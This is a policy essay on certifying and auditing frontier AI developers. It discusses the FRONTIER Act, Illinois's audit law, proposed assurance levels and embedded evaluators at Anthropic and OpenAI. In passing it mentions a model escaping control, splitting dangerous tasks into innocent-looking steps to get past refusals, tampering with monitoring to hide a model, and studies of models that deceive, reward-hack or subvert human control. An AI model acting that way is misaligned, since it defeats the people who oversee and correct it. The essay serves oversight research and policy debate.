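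The IVO must report at least every six months, so its next report is due by July 15. On August 3, the IVO concludes that an unreleased model could escape Larkspur's control and cause a catastrophe at any moment. It must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours of reaching that conclusion, so an IVO that hesitates for weeks over ambiguous evidence would not miss the deadline. The secretary can then suspend work on the model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it after making a new finding. The penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can lead to ten years in prison. Larkspur can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order.

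If the IVO carelessly misses the danger and the model kills people, the victims could sue Larkspur but probably not the IVO. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. The victims would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. The bill gives the developer no immunity, whereas Ball would protect the developer. Without some protection, few organizations might accept a client whose mistakes could bankrupt them. But a negligent IVO would have little to fear except losing its license and reputation.

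### Where the bill stands

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill does not appear to have advanced since. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, a broader framework for AI legislation, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The draft, which appeared in June 2026, would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To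 Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Leading members of both parties harshly criticized the draft, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

The FRONTIER Act would override fewer state laws, but with no end date. States could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, external audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws as targets. A voluntary certificate such as Connecticut's would probably survive, since it imposes no duty on developers. The 26 attorneys general asked Congress to preserve the states' ability to oversee the industry, so this part of the bill is likely to meet resistance even from supporters of compulsory audits.

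### Illinois's audit law

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, must have a safety framework and hire an auditor. The audit requirement starts 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Only large frontier developers have these two duties, but smaller ones must still publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the law.

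The auditing section of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* closely resembles the federal bill's compliance audit provision. The developer selects and pays the auditor, the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor may see unredacted documents under security restrictions. Illinois does not license auditors and has no equivalent of the IVO. An auditor checks whether the developer has a framework covering the required subjects and follows it, so a developer that commits to little could pass.

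Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Such standards exist for audits of financial statements, but there is little comparable for frontier AI safety. myrewind935's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that, after Anthropic and others raised concerns, legislators moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of an audit and the protection of proprietary information. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the later date gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Unlike the federal IVO requirement, the Illinois duty will start on schedule whether or not there are enough competent auditors.

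The penalties are modest for companies of this size. Levi and colleagues put them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A first penalty would be at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's yearly revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million.

Congress could still override the law, or a court could strike it down, before the first audit. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome. AP reported in June that the White House had given no indication that it had sued any state over such a law.

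### Government examiners first

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants compulsory examinations but does not think private verifiers are ready to do them. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, states that "no healthy IVO market exists today." Government examiners would therefore do all the work at first. One group would test the models. Another, modeled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, would inspect each developer's safety practices. ARI wants both because tests can reveal that a model crossed a danger threshold and the developer did nothing, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran its own tests.

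Private verifiers (IVOs) would join only after a designated official certified that enough of them were competent in an area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government and an IVO chosen by the developer would then both examine the developer in that area. If the market matured further, a second IVO, assigned by the government, would take over most of the government's examinations. The government would always keep some so that its staff stayed skilled enough to check the IVOs' work.

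Under ARI's plan, IVOs would check only compliance and never rule on adequacy, because deciding how safe is safe enough shapes the next set of federal standards and is therefore a matter of public policy. Under the FRONTIER Act, that judgment is the IVO's main job. ARI has the better argument on principle, particularly given the bill's test of benefits against risks, because a private company has no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. ARI's plan also sets minimum standards that the regulator can tighten but cannot loosen in a way that lowers the safety margin.

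ARI also goes further to keep verifiers independent. Developers would pay fees into a fund that the regulator administers, and no IVO could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Examiners would rotate and face restrictions on moving to jobs at the companies they examine. Assigning the second examiner may help even more, because a lenient IVO would risk another organization finding what it had overlooked. If a developer passed its chosen IVO's examination but not the assigned IVO's, the regulator would investigate the difference and could reconsider an IVO's accreditation.

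ARI rejects any legal protection for developers, so passing an examination would bring "no immunity, safe harbor, or presumption against liability." To help the market start, ARI would allow IVOs some protection while the government was examining the same risks, then reduce it as the IVOs' work became essential. ARI would give much less protection to an IVO that, like Larkspur under the FRONTIER Act, was the sole judge of whether the safeguards were adequate.

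Staffing is the weak point of ARI's plan, which needs dedicated money and special hiring powers from the start. Ball doubts that Congress would fund an AI regulator properly. If it provided too little money, the early examinations would be superficial, and no private verifier could yet fill the gap. ARI expects that the government could not continuously examine every developer and risk as the industry grew, so its plan leaves room for IVOs. The FRONTIER Act has the opposite weakness, because its adequacy assessments depend entirely on private organizations coming forward. ARI's system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so legislators would at least have to decide whether it was working.

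### Self-assessment and outside assessment in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a company sells a "high-risk" AI system. For most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the company does the assessment itself, with no outside assessor. It then declares that the system complies and puts the CE mark on it.

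Systems that identify or categorize people by their bodies, such as facial recognition, face a stricter rule. Their maker may do its own assessment only if it has fully applied officially recognized technical standards. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the procedures in those laws, which often require a notified body. The CE mark appears in every case, followed by the notified body's identification number if one took part. A buyer who does not know to look for the number could easily mistake a company's own declaration for an independent certificate.

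According to the act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment at first because existing certifiers had gained their experience in product safety, and AI involves different risks. They were responding to the same shortage of qualified assessors that worries critics in the United States. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but that year EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

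Frontier models come under a separate part of the act, which has applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce severe risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. They do not need a notified body's approval to release a model. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

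## The case for letting an audit profession grow before the law requires it

The compulsory schemes in Illinois and Congress assume that competent auditors will appear once the law creates work for them. Some people want to build the profession first. They argue that a badge will mean little until auditors have shared standards, methods that have been tested, and something to lose if their work is careless. They also argue that developers, customers and insurers can start paying for audits now.

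*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his coauthors include Dean Ball and staff of several organizations that evaluate AI models, so some of them would gain from more auditing. They propose a government-backed overseer of auditors and audit requirements in public contracts, and they see a case for a general legal duty. But they expect corner-cutting if demand for audits exceeds the supply of people able to do them, and a company could then earn a badge by passing a superficial check.

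Developers have some reason to pay for audits even when no law requires them. An auditor may find a flaw before it causes an expensive accident, and a good report may persuade a cautious hospital or bank to buy. Customers can all rely on one thorough audit instead of each attempting their own. Insurers need data on risks they cannot otherwise price. Some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from ordinary policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those exclusions quickly. A business that knows its policy excludes AI-related harm has a reason to buy separate coverage, and the insurer selling it has reason to ask whether anyone has audited the model.

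A small market of this kind already exists. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint product from AICPA, an American accountants' association, and AIUC, an AI insurance company. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. But customers and insurers cannot pressure every frontier developer. Safe Superintelligence Inc., for example, does not prioritize selling to businesses, so it may have no buyer to insist on an audit.

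### Auditing the whole company

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company that made it. A developer usually runs many models, and the one it sells may be the safest of them. The developer may also loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in chat may still carry out a dangerous task when other software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. A company may guard its public service well but keep its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on poorly guarded servers, where a thief could copy them and run the models without their safeguards.

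Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to examine a company's models and the software around them, its computing hardware, and its governance. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so if a company cannot explain what thousands of its chips were doing for a month, it may have trained a model the auditor has not seen. Governance includes who can approve a release, how staff respond to incidents, and whether the company tolerates cutting corners. The audit would also cover more kinds of harm than the FRONTIER Act does, including emotional dependence on chatbots.

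The attack on Hugging Face supports this wider view. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does evaluations inside AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the agents were still in testing, so an audit of the finished product would have come too late.

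### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last column gives their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible. For the top two levels, they assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring failures in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already |
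| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, internal records, interviews across departments | Carelessness; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff do not follow | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
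| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of yet | Possibly late 2027 |

Suppose Larkspur, the imaginary developer from the FRONTIER Act example, secretly trains a model, never tests it, and lets its own programmers use it. An AAL-1 auditor would examine the public model, accept Larkspur's description of its other work, and probably find nothing wrong. At AAL-2, an interview or a sample of computing records might expose the secret model, but only if the auditor picked the right person or the right week. An AAL-3 auditor would compare all of Larkspur's computing use with its declared training runs and would probably notice the gap. Larkspur might still hide the model by tampering with the monitoring system, so AAL-4 adds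 checks on the hardware.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did one of the first AAL-1 audits when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

These limits restrict what a badge could accurately indicate. An AAL-1 audit reveals little about a company beyond the system the auditor examined, so it could not support a "responsible developer" badge. An AAL-2 audit might, as long as the public understands that the audit relied on the assumption that the company was not actively deceiving the auditor.

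Cost is a smaller obstacle. The paper's very rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Like the IVO fees under the FRONTIER Act, these are small sums for a large frontier developer.

### When findings expire

AI companies change their products so often that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Under the plan, each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lose its full status until an auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would examine governance once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor anything that can change from day to day.

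A certificate might depend on a filter that blocks requests for malware. If the developer switched the filter off, monitoring software would alert the auditor, who could mark the certificate as under review the same day. With an ordinary annual certificate, customers might not find out for months.

It is hard to decide which changes to a model should require another review by the auditor, because there is no agreed threshold for how much its abilities must grow. A threshold that is too low would keep certificates under review almost permanently, while one that is too high could let a series of small updates produce a very different model under the old certificate.

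### Who would check the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a tiered accreditation program. Individual auditors would first show that they understand AI systems, audit methods and professional ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organizations would qualify through their staff's credentials and their own quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let audit teams draw on university researchers.

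A nonprofit would oversee the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It would write standards for the government to approve, inspect audits, and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reach the same conclusion. A nonprofit could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

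The paper suggests protecting the overseer from capture by letting several governments appoint board members and giving many seats to people from outside both AI and auditing. It also urges research into alternatives to having auditees pay their auditors.

An overseer would need a law to give it these powers. In the meantime, the paper proposes that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality, including how often two auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. These assessments could damage a careless auditor's reputation but could not stop it from working.

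### What six companies have accepted

Some developers have accepted outside examination before any of this machinery exists. The commitments that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026, are known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after President Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord calls for four layers of control:

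- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

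The accord gave no dates, but the White House announced some on December 3. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by December 31, 2026. It must also announce by then how it will put its technical controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and by then the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

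Desai notes that the accord also does not define what qualifications an auditor needs, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and could profit from stricter qualifications, but the accord does leave these points undefined. A developer could let the firm that designed its controls audit them, or limit the audit to one product, and still claim to have kept its promise.

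The accord also has no legal force. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

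Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access." A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space, and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside the largest banks.

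METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use redactions to hide embarrassing findings.

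OpenAI's terms are narrower. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations that study AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert human control, whether training encourages this, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo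 Research also obtained the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least learn what it could not examine.

These arrangements are hard to place on the four-level scale. METR's access at Anthropic goes well beyond AAL-1, and Brundage and colleagues list embedded auditors among the simpler ways to monitor a company continuously. But AAL-2 requires accredited auditors, and AAL-3 requires an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself, and frontier AI auditing does not appear to have either yet.

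### Britain's roadmap and ISO/IEC 42001

The UK government also chose to start with the people who do the checking. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered certifying individual professionals, certifying methods such as a test for bias, and accrediting whole firms. It thought the market was too immature for the last two. Standards were still developing, and certifying a method could imply that experts agreed on it when they did not.

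According to the roadmap, Britain already had 524 companies selling AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and reporting on whether people can trust them. Together they added about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. But no UKAS-accredited organization was certifying people's competence in AI assurance, so customers had trouble telling good providers from bad ones.

The government planned a consortium that would spend its first year on groundwork, including a voluntary code of ethics. It would also help define the skills assurance providers need and the information they need from developers. Professional certification would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors. A separate £11 million fund would support new assurance methods, with applications opening in spring 2026. The roadmap does not cover certifying AI products, so it would not create a badge, though it could supply qualified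 auditors for a badge scheme.

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, is further along. When the UK government published its roadmap, UKAS was running a pilot to accredit certifiers for it. But such a certificate covers a company's procedures, not the safety of its models.

Suppose a developer's procedures require a risk assessment and a director's signature before each release. The certifier samples ten releases and finds both for each one. The company could pass even if its latest assessment relied on a test that was too easy, or if the director read that the model could help someone build a weapon and signed anyway. The certifier would object to a missing assessment, but the standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be.

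The certificate still has some value, because a company that cannot find its own test records is unlikely to keep more demanding promises. A badge scheme could require the certificate as a first step and have other assessors examine the models.

### Whether companies can write their own terms

Critics object that voluntary assurance lets a developer decide what outsiders may see, how long they may stay, and whether to invite them back. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, as Anthropic had. Two months later OpenAI announced its pilot, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's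 commitment. OpenAI had broken no law, so critics could do little more than object.

Anthropic's more generous terms have the same weakness. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but nothing in them appears to prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiners.

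The complaint about independence rests partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Staffing may be easier to fix, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

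Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative in late 2026 was no inside access, since Illinois will not require its first audits until 2028. Publishing the terms also puts some pressure on companies. Critics could see how far OpenAI's pilot fell short because Altman's pledge and Anthropic's offer were both public. Brundage and colleagues add that early norms about access shape what regulators can realistically require later. Once METR has worked inside Anthropic for a year without leaking secrets, other developers will find it harder to argue that such access is impossible.

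This is a good argument for using the pilots to train auditors and test methods, but not for basing a badge on them, because a developer with something to hide can refuse to take part or negotiate a scope that avoids the problem. To use these audits for a badge, a government would have to set non-negotiable minimum terms. It could borrow some from the pilots, such as METR's protection from a veto and Apollo Research's right to describe the limits of its work.

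Delaying a legal requirement may also slow the profession's growth. An audit firm deciding whether to train fifty specialists can be much surer of demand if the law will require audits from 2028 than if its only prospective clients are six companies that could change their minds.

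## The case against certifying AI developers

Certification is opposed by groups that otherwise agree on little. In January 2026, the opponents of California's SB 813 included the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), the state's consumer attorneys, the Abundance Institute (a think tank skeptical of regulation), and the trade association TechNet, according to the Senate floor analysis on GovBuddy. Some critics fear a badge would reassure people without protecting them. Others would rather have the government examine developers itself, and still others think certification would burden companies and expose them to political pressure.

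### A badge could mislead the public

People who see a badge will assume that a competent assessor has found the developer safe enough, but critics doubt that anyone can establish this yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Assessors also struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

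The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil rights in technology, thinks outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in expertise that a company's own reviewers lack. But a companion paper, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warns that a poorly designed system could miss the most important risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people." Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. An employer can still cite a clean audit when a rejected applicant complains, so the audit may help the company even if it changes nothing.

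*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that bill's first version, shows how a state could give official backing to weak oversight. The attorney general would have had to designate at least one certifier and could not have modified a certifier's plan. Each certifier would have audited its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, estimated that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. The committee predicted that certifiers competing for clients would lower their standards. The bill's author then agreed to weaken the bill's legal protection and to have the attorney general write conflict-of-interest rules and minimum requirements for certifiers' plans. Better drafting can therefore fix some of these weaknesses, but it cannot make the tests more accurate.

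Certifying the assessors may help less than it seems. For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance or know it well. They broadly agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should accredit the assessors. Some said that standards had narrowed what they could examine. An assessor following a standard written for hiring software, for instance, might never check whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

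Groves and colleagues still want a profession to develop, but they conclude that certifying its members is "not a silver bullet." They recommend separate tracks for different specialties, because someone who can assess a bank's AI may know little about social media. The fifteen interviews show that experienced practitioners have not agreed on what an AI auditor should know, though the sample is too small to show how common each opinion is.

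Groves and colleagues also call an assessor "third-party" only if it has no contract with the company it assesses. They call an assessor that the company hires "second-party," although they admit that the distinction can be unclear. This is awkward for anyone designing a badge, because the auditors in Illinois and the IVOs under the FRONTIER Act would all be second-party by this definition, regardless of what the public took "independent" to mean.

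Supporters of certification concede much of this. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an op-ed from Fathom, describes the science of measuring AI as nowhere near what serious oversight needs and adds that "we are flying blind." But supporters argue that the public already depends on what developers say about themselves, so even a limited outside check is an improvement if people can see its limits.

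The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, describes how to make those limits visible. Evaluators should keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the access they had. Each developer should admit several organizations with different expertise and encourage them to say where they disagree.

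These conditions would make a detailed report more trustworthy but do less for a badge, since most people who see a badge will never open the report behind it. Critics also doubt the forum's rules on independence, because its standard for evaluators does not check for recent employment at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers (Bak-Coleman 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*). Evaluators may also go easy on a developer in the hope of being invited back. Disclosure rules can cover past employment and job offers, but an evaluator who wants to keep its access has nothing specific to disclose.

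### The government could do the work itself

Other critics want developers to be checked, but not by private organizations. A coalition that included the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 813 would "privatize government regulatory authority" over a critical industry. The coalition thought legislators should regulate AI developers like makers of other products that could cause substantial harm. ARI's plan to start with government examiners is a moderate version of this idea.

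A stricter version would require developers to get a government license before releasing a model. A paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted by the AI Now Institute, describes this option and compares it to licensing in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. The same passage cites a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent of respondents supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. The poll was taken before ChatGPT came out, so it is a poor guide to current opinion.

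In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The program would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Government testers would attack the models' safeguards with methods at least as strong as those they expect from real attackers, and some tests would be classified. A developer that released a covered model without complying, even as a free download, would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

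A developer can sell its models without a certificate, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers to take part in the program in order to release a model. Biometric Update describes no score that a model would have to reach. The developer would receive a report on its model's risks rather than a badge.

The bill therefore also falls short of full approval regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, define as minimum experiments combined with a government license that depends at least partly on them. Hawley and Blumenthal would start with the experiments and leave licensing for later. Within 360 days, the secretary of energy would have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system, including proposals for licensing. A broader bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn has a similar testing program and also anticipates licensing, according to the Free State Foundation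 (2026).

Suppose testers find that a new model from the imaginary developer Larkspur could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. A private certifier would refuse the badge, but Larkspur could still release the model. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Larkspur would receive an alarming report but could apparently still release the model if it had cooperated. Under a licensing system, it would have to fix the model or keep it off the market.

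Government examiners would have advantages over private certifiers. They don't compete for clients, so a developer could not shop for a lenient examiner. They can also use classified knowledge about weapons that most private certifiers lack, and they answer to elected officials when they decide how much danger is acceptable.

Private verifiers would not remove the need for government officials, though their supporters usually argue that the government lacks the people. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favors the FRONTIER Act because it draws on the expertise and greater capacity of private specialists. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen called an earlier draft "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce it.

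Timing is a more serious problem for any system built around release. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told lawmakers that testing before release is not enough and that they should also require reports of harmful incidents. A ban on release would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which came from unreleased agents. These are good reasons to doubt that a release license would be enough, but they hardly apply to government examiners who work inside a company all year.

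### Costs, secrets and political pressure

Opponents of regulation object to both the private and public versions. NetChoice (2026), a trade association, testified against the Illinois audit law in May 2026, arguing that compulsory audits would be "theater" because frontier AI safety had no recognized auditing standards or certified auditors. It also argued that an auditor could not judge whether a risk was unreasonable when the bill did not specify whether a 0.1 percent chance was acceptable.

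That complaint applies more to judging adequacy than to checking compliance, and Illinois requires auditors only to check compliance. NetChoice's claim about standards is harder to answer, and it closely matches the Center for Democracy and Technology's doubts about evaluations. As an alternative, NetChoice suggested studying whether qualified auditors and methods existed, and not requiring audits until they did.

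NetChoice also argued that compliance costs hurt startups more than large companies. The Illinois and federal audit duties apply only to large developers, so startups avoid most of the direct burden. But small firms could need a voluntary badge if hospitals and government agencies refused to buy from anyone without one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the lightest frontier audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. That is 6 to 12 percent of yearly revenue for a company with $5 million in sales, and about 0.1 percent for one with $500 million. A smaller company should be cheaper to audit, but probably not a hundred times cheaper. Public money could reduce small firms' disadvantage, and the European think tank interface wants governments to support the market for assessments with grants and competitions.

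Developers also worry about giving assessors access to confidential information. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice said that the auditing rules in the draft Great American AI Act "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a safety group, replied that going without independent verifiers was the greater risk. The FRONTIER Act's redaction rules keep secrets out of published reports, but a careless assessor could still leak them. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create a larger risk, because if officials kept copies of several companies' weights, a thief could steal them all from one place.

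Delaying approval can also lead to deaths. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, which builds on a 2023 article by Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, compares approval of AI models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. The agency first approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe, and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure. Officials get blamed when they approve a harmful drug but rarely when people die waiting for a useful one, so they tend to be too cautious. This is a strong argument against making every model wait for a license. It hardly applies to a voluntary badge, which a developer can seek after release, and *An FDA for AI* accepts voluntary testing and work on standards.

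Some opponents doubt that a voluntary certification scheme would stay voluntary. In May 2026 the White House called off the signing of an order on reviewing frontier models about three hours before the ceremony. According to Lawfare, President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had relayed industry fears that voluntary review could become licensing. Tech Policy Press reported that the order's drafters had already rewritten it to forbid mandatory licensing, but Sacks was still worried.

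Later events gave him some support. According to Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, the White House issued an order that called its testing voluntary, but when Anthropic later expanded access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to keep foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found this so hard to enforce that it shut the models down for weeks. Londoño calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise." In August the White House reportedly decided to keep its updated testing framework secret. Londoño (2026) argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that this secrecy would lead people to suspect favoritism behind any approval and retaliation behind any refusal.

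The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to China, where officials began with a light registration system for AI but later withheld approval until a model's politics satisfied them. A US administration with the power to block a developer's revenue could also extract concessions.

The Anthropic episode happened without any certification law, so it partly supports having one. Public criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal would make political pressure harder to hide, and in a July article for Cato, Londoño asks Congress for clear parameters and limits on regulators. But a certification scheme would also give politicians a new way to apply pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, a president who wanted to punish a developer could press the under secretary who licenses verifiers to threaten the developer's verifier.

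### The disputed facts

Some of this disagreement is about principle. Evidence cannot settle whether a private organization should ever decide how much danger the public must accept. But supporters and opponents also make conflicting predictions, and other industries have tried enough similar schemes to test many of them.

- Whether certifiers go easy on the companies that pay them. The California Senate analysis expected a race to the bottom, while Ball expects the threat of losing a license to prevent one. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have developers pay into a common assessment fund, which is worth the trouble only if direct payment distorts judgment.
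- Whether good grades go with fewer accidents. Certifiers may reward whatever is easiest to check, such as complete paperwork, and a developer with excellent paperwork may be no less likely to cause a disaster.
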